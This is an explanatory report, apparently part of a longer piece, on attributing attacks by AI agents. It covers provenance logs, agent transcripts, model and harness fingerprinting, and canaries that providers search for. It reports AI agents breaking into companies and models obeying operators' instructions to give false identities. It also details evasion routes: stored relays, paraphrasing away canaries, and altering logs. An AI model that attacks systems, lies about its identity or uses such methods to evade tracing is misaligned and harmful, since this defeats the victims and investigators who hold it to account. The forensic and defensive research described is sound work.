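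This is a best case for the investigator. A real command may take several packets, which the monitor would have to separate from acknowledgements and other routine traffic. Unrelated agents that work at a regular pace could also alternate for long periods by chance. Researchers would have to test the method on recordings of many agents before anyone relied on ten commands as evidence.

Much of this advantage disappears when agents share a relay. If 100 agents send commands through one connection and each has one command in transit, p rises to 100. The investigator then needs about 50,000 packets, and chaff making up about 1% of the traffic could hide the link. Tracing would be easier if each agent used a separate connection that the monitor could distinguish.

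Even an agent working alone can avoid waiting for each result by giving C a script or using a stored relay. In that case, neither a delay limit nor a longer recording will help, and investigators need records from the machines and services involved.

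## What can records on the hijacked machines show that timing cannot?

Suppose an agent sends C a script and disconnects, and the script attacks D six hours later. Timing can't link the agent to the attack, but C's operating system received the script, stored it, started it and opened the connection to D. If C logged those steps, the investigator can follow them back to the connection that delivered the script, despite the six-hour delay.

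### Following causes backwards

Investigators can turn such a log into a provenance graph, a record of which processes (running programs), files and connections affected which others. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of reconstruction to BackTracker, a Linux tool that Samuel King and Peter Chen introduced in 2003.

The investigator starts with something clearly wrong, such as a file that shouldn't exist. BackTracker then reads the log backwards. It finds the process that wrote the file, whatever started that process, any files or network data the process had read, and so on. It uses time only to put events in order. A process that read a file at noon can't have been affected by a change to the file at one o'clock, so BackTracker ignores the change.

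BackTracker could trace events only within one machine. King, Mao and colleagues extended it in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* by also logging what each machine sent and received. They linked a sending record to a receiving record if both had the same addresses and the same sequence number, which computers use to keep a connection's data in order.

In an invented example with three machines, an investigator has found a file of stolen data, export.zip, on machine D. A port is a number that helps distinguish one connection from others between the same machines.

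| Machine | Time | Event | Part of the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 16:05:20 | Backup program reads export.zip | No, the file already existed |
| D | 16:05:12 | Copying program writes export.zip | Yes (starting point) |
| D | 16:05:10 | Command shell starts the copying program | Yes |
| D | 16:05:08 | Login service starts the shell | Yes |
| D | 16:05:07 | Login service receives a connection from C, port 50122 | Yes, so continue on C |
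| C | 16:05:07 | Script connects to D from port 50122 | Yes |
| C | 16:05:00 | Scheduler starts the script | Yes |
| C | 12:30:00 | Web server receives a customer's request | No, the script already existed |
| C | 10:02:31 | Shell writes the script and schedules it | Yes |
| C | 10:02:15 | Web server starts the shell | Yes |
| C | 10:02:14 | Web server receives a connection from B, port 41870 | Yes, so continue on B |
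| B | 10:02:14 | Shell connects to C from port 41870 | Yes |
| B | 10:01:50 | Login service starts the shell | Yes |
| B | 10:01:49 | Login service receives a connection from A, port 39004 | Yes (end of B's records) |

The script on C connects the two halves of the attack, even though B had disconnected hours earlier. The investigator has traced the attack back to A and now needs A's records to find out which run was responsible.

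King and colleagues tested their system on twelve machines while simulated users created a lot of ordinary activity. They broke into five of the machines one after another, through three kinds of server. Starting from a suspicious program on the third machine, the system followed the attack back to the first and then forward to the other two. It narrowed more than 814,000 logged objects and 2 gigabytes of network traffic to 420 objects and 19 packets.

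They also compared their approach with the timing methods of Zhang and Paxson and of Wang and Reeves. Theirs can follow an attack that involves no live session, but it loses the trail if the intruder passes through a single unmonitored machine. They therefore thought it mainly suited networks under one organisation's control. OpenAI's agents crossed several organisations' systems on their way into Hugging Face.

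### When everything seems connected

The table leaves out every request that C's web server had received before 10:02. Suppose the server is a single process that has been running for three weeks and has answered 400,000 requests. The operating system's log shows that the process received all of them and then started a shell, but not which request caused it to. Any of them could have, and each came from another machine with its own history.

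This problem is called dependency explosion. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) attributes it to long-running processes, which build up long and noisy histories. *ProGQL* (2025) points to the methods themselves, which mostly identify dependencies from the order of events.

Shared files add to the problem. Linux keeps a list of current logins in one file, which each new login reads and changes, so every login appears to depend on all the earlier ones. King and Chen set up a machine as bait, and in a real attack on it, a day's log contained 155,344 objects. BackTracker found 5,281 that could have affected the suspicious file. Filtering out shared files and other common sources of noise left 24, which showed how the attacker got in.

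Researchers have developed several other remedies, each with its own drawback:

- **Splitting up long-running processes.** If a web server's log marks where each request begins and ends, the investigator can treat each request as a separate process. Someone usually has to modify the program first.
- **Following suspicious branches first.** In the test with twelve machines, King and colleagues followed only connections that Snort, a network monitoring tool, had flagged. An attack that Snort missed would have been left out.
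- **Guessing from how attacks usually work.** Many worms start a shell immediately after breaking in, so the most recent request is probably the guilty one. An intruder can defeat this rule by waiting for an innocent request to arrive before starting the shell.
- **Adding expert knowledge.** *ProGQL* lets an investigator describe what to look for as part of the search, but the investigator has to know what that is.

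The logs also take up a lot of storage. BackTracker's log grew by 1.2 gigabytes a day on a very busy machine, and logging slowed the machine by 9%. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) reports that logs can exceed several gigabytes a day on a single machine. Even at one gigabyte a day, a company with 1,000 machines would need 90 terabytes to keep three months of logs. Deleting parts of the graph saves space, but investigators may later need the deleted parts.

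AI agents create a version of the problem that operating-system records can't solve. Sardianos and colleagues point out that one agent can influence another through ordinary text, which leaves no link in these records. When an agent reads another agent's note on a message board, for example, the operating system may record only a web request. And because a model works from all the text in its context, any part of that text might have caused its next action.

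### How well investigators can trace real alerts

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive recent test in *SherAgent*. They worked with the security team of a large internet company that receives thousands of alerts a day, and studied why its investigations failed. Missing log records and dependency explosion were two of the main reasons.

In one example, Python, a program that runs scripts, contacted a malicious address. The attacker had downloaded a compressed folder, extracted what looked like a text file and renamed it as a script. The log contained no record of Python opening the script, so ordinary backtracking ended at the harmless Windows program that displays folders.

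SherAgent uses a language model to fill such gaps. The model searches the log through a fixed set of query templates, reads the text of commands and file paths, and selects which branches to follow. In this example, it found the script's name in a command, detected the renaming, and traced the file back to its download.

In experiments, SherAgent successfully investigated 92.2% of alerts, 31.1 percentage points more than the company's earlier language-model tool and 63.7 points more than the best academic system tested. An investigation took less than four minutes and cost under 10 cents in model fees. SherAgent has since processed 53,849 alerts at the company, and staff who checked 980 of them found a success rate above 96%.

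These figures are impressive, but the task was easier than tracing an agent across the internet. The team could search records from systems the company ran or monitored, and many of the alerts came from common attacks, such as hijacking servers to mine cryptocurrency. A trace counted as successful if it found how the attacker got in, even if it didn't identify the attacker.

A link that a model infers from a file name is also weaker evidence than a logged event, because the model can be wrong. The company's earlier tool reported a high success rate, but when people checked its reports, only 64.7% were correct. The errors came mainly from plausible but wrong explanations that the model had written. An investigator who wants to use SherAgent's output to accuse someone should check each inferred step against the original records.

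### When the intruder leaves a file instead of a connection

A provenance graph can connect events on C that are separated by a delay, but in a stored relay the delay happens on someone else's service. Suppose a run uploads a file called job-17 to a storage account at 09:10 and disconnects. C checks the account every hour, downloads the file at 10:00 and attacks D. C then uploads the results at 10:04, and a different run collects them at 13:30.

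As with the dataset mailbox at Hugging Face, there is no pair of live flows to match. The run and C connected to the storage service 50 minutes apart, and C would have kept visiting every hour even if no one had left it any work.

If the service logs uploads and downloads, its records can supply the link. The investigator can treat job-17 as a file and apply BackTracker's rule by finding the last version anyone uploaded before C downloaded it at 10:00. If someone replaced that version with a harmless one at 10:30, the investigator needs the earlier version, or at least a record that it existed.

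King and colleagues did something similar with email, which is also a stored relay because a server holds each message until the recipient collects it. They modified a mail server to link its network traffic with message identifiers, and a mail reader to report which message the user had open. Their system traced a virus from an infected machine back through the mail server to the machine that had sent it.

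Several kinds of record can take the place of timing:

| Record | What it can link | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Object name and version | The upload of a file and its later download | Someone may reuse the name for different content |
| Upload and download log | An account or address and each use of the file | Strangers can also download a public file |
| Account identifier | Activity on different days or from different machines | The account may be stolen or shared |
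| Reused credential | The theft of a password and its later use | Several intruders may have the same password |
| File hash | Copies of a file on different machines, whatever their names | Unrelated intruders may use the same public tool |

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Hashes would have been of limited use in tracing OpenAI's agents until investigators decoded the data the agents had scrambled.

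These records are more convincing together. If the upload log shows that an account wrote job-17, C's log shows that the same file started the attack, and the results went back to that account, a coincidence is very unlikely. An investigator still has to show who was using the account.

Two sessions linked by a stolen password are hard to connect in a provenance graph. If an intruder steals a password in one session and logs in with it the next day, BackTracker can trace the second session back only to the login. A human intruder may have kept the password only in their own memory between sessions. An agent's memory is text, which its harness may have saved.

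### What an agent's software leaves behind

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant that people run on their own machines. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, gave it a series of tasks and copied the disk after each one. Comparing the copies showed which files each task had created or changed.

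The most informative source was the session transcript, a file that records the conversation between the user and the agent and every tool the agent used, with the exact command and its result. Each command and its result share an identifier, so an investigator can often trace a command back to the request that led to it.

| Question | Where OpenClaw may hold the answer | Complication |
|---|---|---|
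| Which model was it using? | Settings and session files, which name the provider and model | The model can change during a session, although the transcript marks the change |
| Which account paid for it? | A file of access keys and login tokens | The keys may be stolen |
| Who gave the instruction? | The transcript, which for Telegram includes the sender's name and user number | Instructions from one agent to another are also labelled as coming from a user |
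| Did anyone ask for this action? | Lists of scheduled tasks and the times they ran | A user may have scheduled the task long before |
| Why did it choose this action? | The model's reasoning, if the provider returned it | Some providers return only a summary, which may not reflect the real reasons |

When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but renames the file and removes it from an index. OpenClaw also keeps a separate log of its own activity. If a command appears in that log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes these logs after 24 hours, so investigators may have only about a day to compare the two.

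A missing trace doesn't prove that nothing happened. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a notes file, even under the same conditions. They tested only one operating system and did not examine the machine's memory or network traffic. OpenClaw was changing quickly during the study, so some of these files may have moved since.

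Other agents leave files too. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) maps what Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI store on a user's machine. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many prompt logs from such programs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed these logs online.

All of these traces are on the machine where the harness runs. If the harness stays on A and only sends commands through B and C, those two machines may hold the commands and any attack code, but probably not the prompts, the model's name or the account. This helps explain why Hugging Face could not tell whose model it was dealing with from the logs of the container on Modal.

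### The agent that ran on a hijacked server

In a 2026 case, the harness was on the hijacked machine itself. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how a friend of the security research group found that someone had broken into a server and was using it to attack others. Before cleaning the server, the friend copied the intruder's working folder. The folder contained Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the intruder had been controlling remotely, and logs from more than 1,000 sessions.

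The logs contained most of the information that network traffic leaves out, including the intruder's prompts, the commands the agents ran, text showing the models' reasoning, and the times when a model refused. They also showed that the models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The logs and other files in the folder documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

They also showed how little the intruder had done himself. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he preferred vague instructions such as "recon this" and let Claude work out the rest. An investigator with only the victims' logs might have thought an expert was behind the attacks.

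Tracing the account would have led to the wrong person. OALABS noticed that the copy of Claude Code had been used for website design and other harmless projects for months before the break-in. It belonged to a software developer whose own server the intruder had broken into on 2 February. Two weeks later, the intruder copied everything on that server, including the developer's Claude Code, to a machine he controlled. Help Net Security adds that the folder held other stolen copies of Claude.

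If Anthropic had searched its records for this activity, it might have found the developer's account. OALABS could use the session logs to separate the two users by putting the sessions in order and seeing where the web design stopped and the hacking began.

The intruder then asked Claude to help edit a CV that included a full name, location and education. The CV alone would be weak evidence, since he could have been editing someone else's, but in another session he confirmed his home internet address while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines. From this and other evidence, the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

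Few cases are likely to be this easy. A more careful intruder would have run the agents on a machine that no victim could search. An agent working without a person may also leave no personal details. A full transcript from one of OpenAI's runs, for example, would have identified the task and perhaps the model, but it would not have included a user's chat about a job application.

### Where the records run out

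Some evidence disappears before anyone knows to look for it. Companies often run programs in containers that they delete after each job, along with any logs they haven't copied elsewhere. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence within reach first. For an AI system, this includes the full text the model was working from, which systems seldom save. Hugging Face was fortunate that the logs on Modal survived.

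An intruder with full control of a machine can delete its records or make them misleading. BackTracker's results can't be trusted once someone has altered the core of the operating system it monitors. Even without deleting anything, an intruder can read many recently changed files before attacking, which makes every program that wrote one of them look like a possible cause.

Copying logs to another machine as they are written protects whatever arrived before the intruder took control. The investigator then has to trust whoever holds the copy. *vCause* (2026) addresses this for logs held in the cloud with causal analysis that investigators can verify. But as Sardianos and colleagues note, proof that nobody has altered a log doesn't show that the log is complete.

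Wrong clocks matter less here than in timing analysis. In the three-machine example, the investigator used the order of events within each machine, and used addresses and port numbers to move between machines. C's clock could be 20 minutes fast without changing the answer, as long as no other connection had used the same numbers around that time. The error matters more when the trail reaches a home internet address. If the provider gave that address to a new customer during those 20 minutes, investigators could be led to the wrong household.

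The most common obstacle may be that the stepping stone kept no useful records. The home and small-office routers in the NCSC's advisory are unlikely to have room for gigabytes of logs a day, and their owners may not know how to retrieve the few logs they keep. If the owner is a company abroad, investigators may need a court order there, and the logs may be gone before they get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that investigators have no standard way to request evidence from AI providers.

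An owner can also destroy the evidence, because someone who finds an intruder will usually want to wipe the server and start again. OALABS had more than 1,000 sessions to study only because its friend copied the folder first.

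## Can behaviour alone show which model was acting?

If the hijacked machines kept no useful records, the trail may end at C. D's owner still has the commands, scripts and requests that reached D, and stepping stones that only forward them leave their content unchanged. Models differ in how they write and how they approach a task, so this material may help identify which model was acting.

Investigators can draw four different conclusions from it, and proving one doesn't prove the next:

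| Conclusion | Example of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent acted | Scripts with notes explaining the agent's reasoning | Harness, model and operator |
| A known harness ran the agent | A server showing that harness's control page | Which models the harness called |
| A particular model family chose the actions | Writing that resembles the family's known style | Version, provider and customer |
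| A particular run or account was responsible | A provider's log of the session | Whether the account holder was in control |

### What gave agents away in 2026

Security companies' reports from late 2026 support the first two conclusions most strongly. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. A summary, *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), puts the number of campaigns at more than ten. Typically, a person broke in, chose the objective and handed over to an agent. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in charge and 1.4 seconds once the agent took over.

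Speed shows only that software sent the commands, because an ordinary attack script can be just as fast. The text of the commands was better evidence of an AI agent. In every campaign, the agents organised their commands under section headers and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, the scripts also contained step-by-step notes on what the agent was doing and why, which would serve no purpose in an ordinary script.

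Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) covers how attackers use AI. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, the signs of AI-written code that Microsoft found included emoji markers and conversational comments. These are weaker evidence of an agent, because a person could have asked a chatbot for the code weeks before using it.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case with more direct signs of AI use. Investigators saw parallel calls to several leading models and structured text files that agents used to pass information to each other. The attacker also told Unit 42 during negotiations that AI agents had done the work. The attacker had reason to exaggerate, but the calls and files supported the claim.

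Investigators usually needed evidence other than behaviour to identify the harness. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) reports on Microsoft's investigation of a break-in at an internet provider. Microsoft linked the break-in to CyberStrikeAI, a harness built for authorised security testing, because the hijacked servers were communicating with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control page. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) quotes Microsoft's caution that this does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work.

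Microsoft also found seven other intrusions with similar task labels, command style and ways of adjusting after a failure. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft could not tie them to one operator or campaign, or confirm that they involved CyberStrikeAI, because it had no control page to connect them. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by its threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant, also describes recent intrusions in terms of the type of harness used, here ARTEX and similar tools.

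Investigators who named a model generally had access to the attacker's own systems or files:

- The security company CrowdStrike identified Claude Code in four attackers' operations. The attackers had left their agents' files in open directories, as Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports.
- Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) covers a criminal who used DeepSeek with a harness called Hermes Agent. Unit 42 learned this from exposed session logs and settings, according to Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*.
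- The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It based this on ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, according to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026).

Even examining an attacker's server may not reveal which model was acting. TrendAI, another security company, examined a server on which CyberStrikeAI had divided an operation among 44 agents. The models behind the agents remained unknown, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

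### Recognising a model by its writing

Pasquini and colleagues tried to identify models using only what a victim can see. They built decoy services that give an intruding agent a reason to write. One decoy appears to hold passwords and keys. To get them, the agent has to state which model it runs on and then write short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment.

Their method compares this writing with samples from known models:

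1. It breaks the text into fragments of two to five characters. The word "roll" gives "ro", "rol", "roll", "ol" and so on.
2. It gives each fragment a score, which is higher if the fragment is common in this text but rare in others.
3. It averages the scores over everything the agent wrote during the attack.
4. It does the same for earlier attacks by each known model, which gives a template for that model.
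5. It subtracts the average of all the known samples, so that habits the models share count for less, and picks the template most similar to the unknown text.

The method measures similarity with RAINBOW's formula, replacing the remainder and the pattern with the scores of the unknown text and the template.

In an invented example with two fragments, after the subtraction, the unknown text scores (2, 1), model X's template is (3, 1) and model Y's is (−1, 2). The similarity is 7 ÷ 7.07, or 0.99, for X and 0 for Y, so the method picks X.

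Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models and four harnesses on seven kinds of attack, usually with six simulated attacks for each pairing of model and harness. The model's writing alone was enough to identify it in 36% to 54% of attacks, depending on the decoy and on whether the samples covered the same kinds of task and harness. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The right model was among the three closest matches in 54% to 78% of attacks. Results ranged from 81% for Grok 4.6 to 21% for GLM-5.3.

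The study's main result is much higher, at 90% to 92%, but most of that comes from agents stating their own model's name. The method uses the stated name if it looks valid and otherwise uses the writing.

The name a model gives for itself can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive. About a third of attacks included at least one false name. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models at some point gave the name of an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so finding that name in D's logs would barely help an investigator identify the model.

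An operator can also tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of attacks, and the accuracy of stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method did just as badly because it accepts any name that looks valid. Accuracy from writing alone fell only from 81% to 77%. But the test used a single kind of attack, which the samples already covered, so these figures are probably too optimistic for a real case.

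### Recognising a model by its actions

An agent's commands and choices can also identify its model. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier system, Trace, that used the shell commands agents ran on a decoy machine. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, which gives a coding agent three pairs of tasks to test whether it checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the instructions and the tests conflict.

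| Method | Evidence | Candidates | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, writing only | Text left on decoy services | 15 models | 36–54% |
| Pasquini and colleagues, combined | Stated names, then text | 15 models | 90–92% |
| Trace | Shell commands on a decoy machine | 7 models, one per family | 98% |
| LIDAR | Full records of chosen coding tasks | 24 models from 8 families | 91–99% |

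The two highest results came from easier conditions. Trace used a single scenario and was never tested on telling apart two models in the same family. LIDAR's testers chose the tasks, saw everything the agent did and collected separate samples for each harness. A victim can't give an intruder a series of coding tests and sees only the actions that reach its own machines. *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies models from their tool calls and the errors that follow, but it also relies on inputs that the tester chooses.

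There is some evidence that these habits carry over to new tasks. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), the identification method's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on tasks that were not used to develop it.

Response times may help too. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a browsing agent from its activity on a website, such as clicks, scrolling and key presses. Pasquini and colleagues describe similar work that also used timing. But a slow stepping stone or a busy model provider can change an agent's response times, so timing is probably less reliable than text when an agent works through hijacked machines.

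### When the model is not on the list

Most of these accuracy figures come from choosing among a fixed list of models. Such a method always picks a model from the list, even if the right one isn't there. This would have been a problem for Hugging Face in July 2026, because most of the agents' actions came from an OpenAI model that nobody outside OpenAI could have sampled. Matching the agents' scripts to the closest public model would have identified the wrong one.

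An investigator therefore also needs a method that can label a model as unknown. Wang and colleagues tested whether LIDAR could do this by including models it had no samples of, from the same families as the known ones. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on known and unknown models, was about 80%. A coin toss would score 50%. If known and unknown models were equally common, LIDAR would make a mistake roughly one time in five.

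### Recognising the harness

Harnesses have fixed rules that can be easier to recognise than a model's style. Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy that tests three of them:

- **Hiding secrets.** Hermes Agent shortens some keys before the model sees them, keeping the first six and last four characters. If the intruder then tries to log in with a key shortened in that way, the harness was probably Hermes Agent. OpenCode and Claude Code leave keys unchanged.
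- **Time limits.** The decoy holds one request open for 150 seconds. Harnesses differ in when they stop waiting and in whether they end the command or leave it running.
- **Parallel work.** When a model asks for several checks at once, some harnesses run them together and others run them one after another.

These rules identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of attacks. A model can interfere with the test by setting its own time limit or asking for one check at a time. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result may partly reflect the model rather than the harness.

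*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) records a browsing agent's encrypted connections, web requests and behaviour in the browser to identify the agent product rather than the model. It uses 30 runs per agent. Stepping stones could spoil some of this evidence. If C only forwards the traffic, D may still receive the connection details of the agent's own software. If the agent runs a program on C that connects to D, D receives that program's connection details instead.

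### Why a match can mislead

A harness doesn't identify its user, because anyone can copy a public one. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) names another open-source harness, Cairn. Taking a tool down doesn't remove existing copies, and attackers kept using ARTEX after its developer took it off GitHub, a code-sharing site. An attacker can also change harnesses. Within about a month, the attacker in Microsoft's case had replaced the CyberStrikeAI control page with a modified version of ARTEX renamed Hounded. An investigator who grouped attacks by harness could therefore split one attacker's operations or combine those of several attackers.

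A single campaign may also use several models. Straiker's *CARLIY0S* describes a criminal group that attacked Latin American banks with a system built on PentAGI, another harness. The system used Kimi, Claude and Grok at different stages, and four Claude-based roles debated which target to attack. If one model chooses the target and another writes the scripts, the text found at D may identify only the model that wrote the scripts.

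The harness and its instructions also affect how a model behaves. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) notes that products built on the same model leave different behavioural patterns. *Agent trajectories as programs* found that some harnesses constrain an agent so tightly that they largely determine its next action. The operator's instructions could have a similar effect, for example by telling the agent to write no comments.

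A model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, may still behave enough like the original to be mistaken for it, so a model that seems to match a public one could be a private version running on someone's own hardware. Fine-tuning may also change the model's behaviour so much that it no longer matches earlier samples from the original. Providers can cause the same mismatch by updating a model without announcing it, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun say makes results hard to reproduce. They expect investigators who have only a system's outside behaviour to reach low-confidence findings.

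Someone could also deliberately make one model imitate another. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a provider can tune a weaker model to reproduce another model's identifying behaviour. That research concerned providers who pass off one model as another, but an attacker might want to do the same to throw suspicion on a competitor or a foreign laboratory. Investigators should be especially careful with clues that are easy to fake, such as a model's name in a script.

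Even a correct match doesn't show which of the model's many customers was using it, and the account may not belong to the attacker. In Unit 42's ransomware case, the attacker used stolen keys to run models through the victim's own cloud account. Identifying the model and its provider could lead investigators back to the victim.

### How investigators can use a match

Behaviour is most useful for deciding which providers to ask first. On the decoy where writing identified models best, the right model was among the three closest matches in about three-quarters of attacks. If each model had only one provider, an investigator could ask the providers of those three models to search their logs and would usually reach the right one. That would save time when logs are about to expire.

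The list is less helpful for models that anyone can download, which made up much of the test by Pasquini and colleagues. The researchers could include few of the most capable closed models because those often refused to carry out the attacks. A match to a closed model would point more clearly to a single provider than a match to a downloadable one.

Investigators can also use behaviour to check a link they have made another way. Suppose a password stolen from D appears in the logs of an account that was using Grok 4.6. If the scripts on D resemble Grok's, the account remains a plausible source. If they clearly resemble another model's, investigators should find out whether the operation used several models or the account got the password from someone else.

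## Can a victim and a model provider find the responsible account together?

A stolen password in a provider's logs can link an account to an attack, but the provider has no particular reason to look for it. The provider sees the model calls, but a call that reads a password list can look much the same whether the agent works for the list's owner or has broken in. The victim knows about the break-in but can't see the logs. Chocron and colleagues use the term "agent attribution" for the problem of combining what the provider and the victim each know, and they designed and tested a way to solve it.

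Their method relies on what the agent reads, which is the one thing both sides can see. The victim controls much of what the agent reads on the victim's machines, and the provider records what the model reads. The victim can place a canary, a piece of distinctive content, where an agent will read it. The provider can then search its logs for that content and find the account that received it.

### From the victim's machine to the provider's logs

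Victims don't contact the provider themselves. They report the attack to an authority, which could be a police agency or a company, that has registered with the provider in advance. The search then has four steps:

1. The authority places a canary where the agent will read it and records when the agent does so.
2. It asks each participating provider whether the agent was using one of its models.
3. Each provider searches the calls it logged around that time.
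4. A provider that finds the canary either deals with the account itself, for example by warning the operator, or gives the account details to the authority.

Placing a canary is easy if the agent accepts messages, as a scam chatbot does. An intruding agent chooses where to go, so the authority has to predict its next move. If the agent is working through the machines on a network in order, the authority can put a canary on the next one. If the authority knows only that the attacker prefers a certain type of company, it has to place canaries at several such companies and wait. Each canary can have a hook, such as a program that records when something opens the file, so the provider knows what time to search.

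Chocron and colleagues note that a passage the agent has already read will also work if it is long enough to be unique, so the authority doesn't always have to plant anything. This could help a victim who discovers the attack too late to set a trap. If D's records show that the intruder opened a file at 16:05, the authority can send providers a passage from that file, as long as the providers still have their logs.

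### Exact text and meaning

Chocron and colleagues use two types of canary. An exact-text canary, which they call lexical, is a string such as a random identifier, a file name or a case number. The provider searches its logs for that exact string.

A semantic, or meaning-based, canary is a pattern that can survive a change of wording. It might be a customer's habit of adding remarks in brackets during a conversation, or a web page built around a countdown timer and a low-stock warning. The provider finds these patterns with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise them.

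If the operator isn't trying to avoid detection, one random string is enough. Otherwise, the authority secretly picks several canaries from a large pool and plants them all. The provider then applies this rule to each session, meaning the series of calls that belong to one conversation or task:

a session matches if it contains at least m of the k planted canaries

Suppose the authority plants five canaries and requires three for a match. A session with four of them matches, while a session with two doesn't, even if it belongs to the attacker. Raising m, the number required, therefore gives fewer false matches but misses more real ones. If several sessions match, the provider ranks them and its staff review the best candidates before acting on any account.

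### A worked search

In this invented example, a provider receives 1,000 calls a second, and the authority knows to within a minute when the agent read the canary. Each unrelated call has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the canary by coincidence.

1,000 × 60 = 60,000 calls to search

60,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.06 expected false matches

The chance of at least one false match is therefore about 6%. If the authority knew only the day, the provider would have to search 86.4 million calls and could expect about 86 false matches.

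A longer exact-text canary solves this problem. If every call contained one random six-digit number, a six-digit canary would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given call by coincidence. In their tests on hacking agents, Chocron and colleagues used random identifiers long enough to make a coincidental match practically impossible, even in a search covering many days.

The wrong account can still match if someone else's model read the same text. While investigating the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face's staff sent data from it to hosted models, so a search for that data might have found the company's own account. The provider can check a match by comparing the commands the model wrote in that session with those recorded on D.

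False matches are a more serious problem for meaning-based canaries, because ordinary text contains the same patterns. If the 60,000 calls come from 6,000 sessions and 1% of unrelated sessions match, the provider must rule out 60 innocent sessions.

The time a search takes depends on how much traffic the provider handled in the chosen period, not on how many years of logs it holds. Chocron and colleagues timed exact-text searches of between 2,000 and 13,000 sessions and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching tokens was about twice as fast as searching characters. However, the same text can be split into different tokens depending on what surrounds it, so a provider searching tokens has to include some of the canary's original context.

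A large provider would have far more traffic than this, but it could divide the search among many computers. Searching by meaning is harder to arrange after a request arrives, because the provider must already have kept either the text of each session or the numbers a model computed while reading it.

### How well it worked

Chocron and colleagues ran experiments on conversations, web pages and hacking challenges. In each, they compared an operator who passed everything straight to the model with one who rewrote or filtered it first. The first and fourth rows of the table show how often individual canaries survived, and the other rows show how often the method found the right session.

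| Test | Nobody interferes | Operator rewrites or filters | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats, exact text | About 100% | About 20% | Almost none |
| Chats, meaning (7 of 20 required) | About 100% | More than 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages, meaning (3 of 5 required) | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 |
| Hacking challenges, exact text | 100% in the main locations | 50–77%, depending on location | Not given |
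| Hacking challenges, meaning (1 of 5 required) | 100% | 100% | Almost none |

The researchers had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write chats and forum threads for 42 scenarios. Half the scenarios were honest, such as customer support, and half were malicious, such as scams and harassment. To imitate an evasive operator, another copy of Qwen paraphrased the other person's messages before the agent's model read them.

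In the main results, only about 20% of the exact-text canaries survived paraphrasing, even though the researchers had told the paraphraser to leave reference codes alone. An appendix gives about 60%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Most of the meaning-based patterns survived.

Forum threads were harder to identify than chats because they were longer (40 posts instead of 12 messages), so unrelated threads contained more of the canary patterns by chance. To keep false matches to about 1%, the researchers had to require a thread to contain at least 13 of the 20 canaries, and they then found only about 73% of the marked threads.

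Real conversations might give worse results than either. Qwen wrote the conversations, inserted the patterns, paraphrased them and supplied the classifier's input, so the classifier may have partly learned how Qwen expresses each pattern. Chocron and colleagues say future tests should use different models for these tasks.

Many agents clean up a page before their model reads it, which can remove a canary even if nobody intends to. In the web experiment, the researchers tested seven cleaning methods on 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Canaries in the visible text nearly always survived cleaning by fixed rules. When another model, GPT-4o-mini, chose which parts of the page to keep, a made-up book number in the visible text survived 85% of the time, an identifier for tracing requests 59%, and a code in a hidden form field less than 2%.

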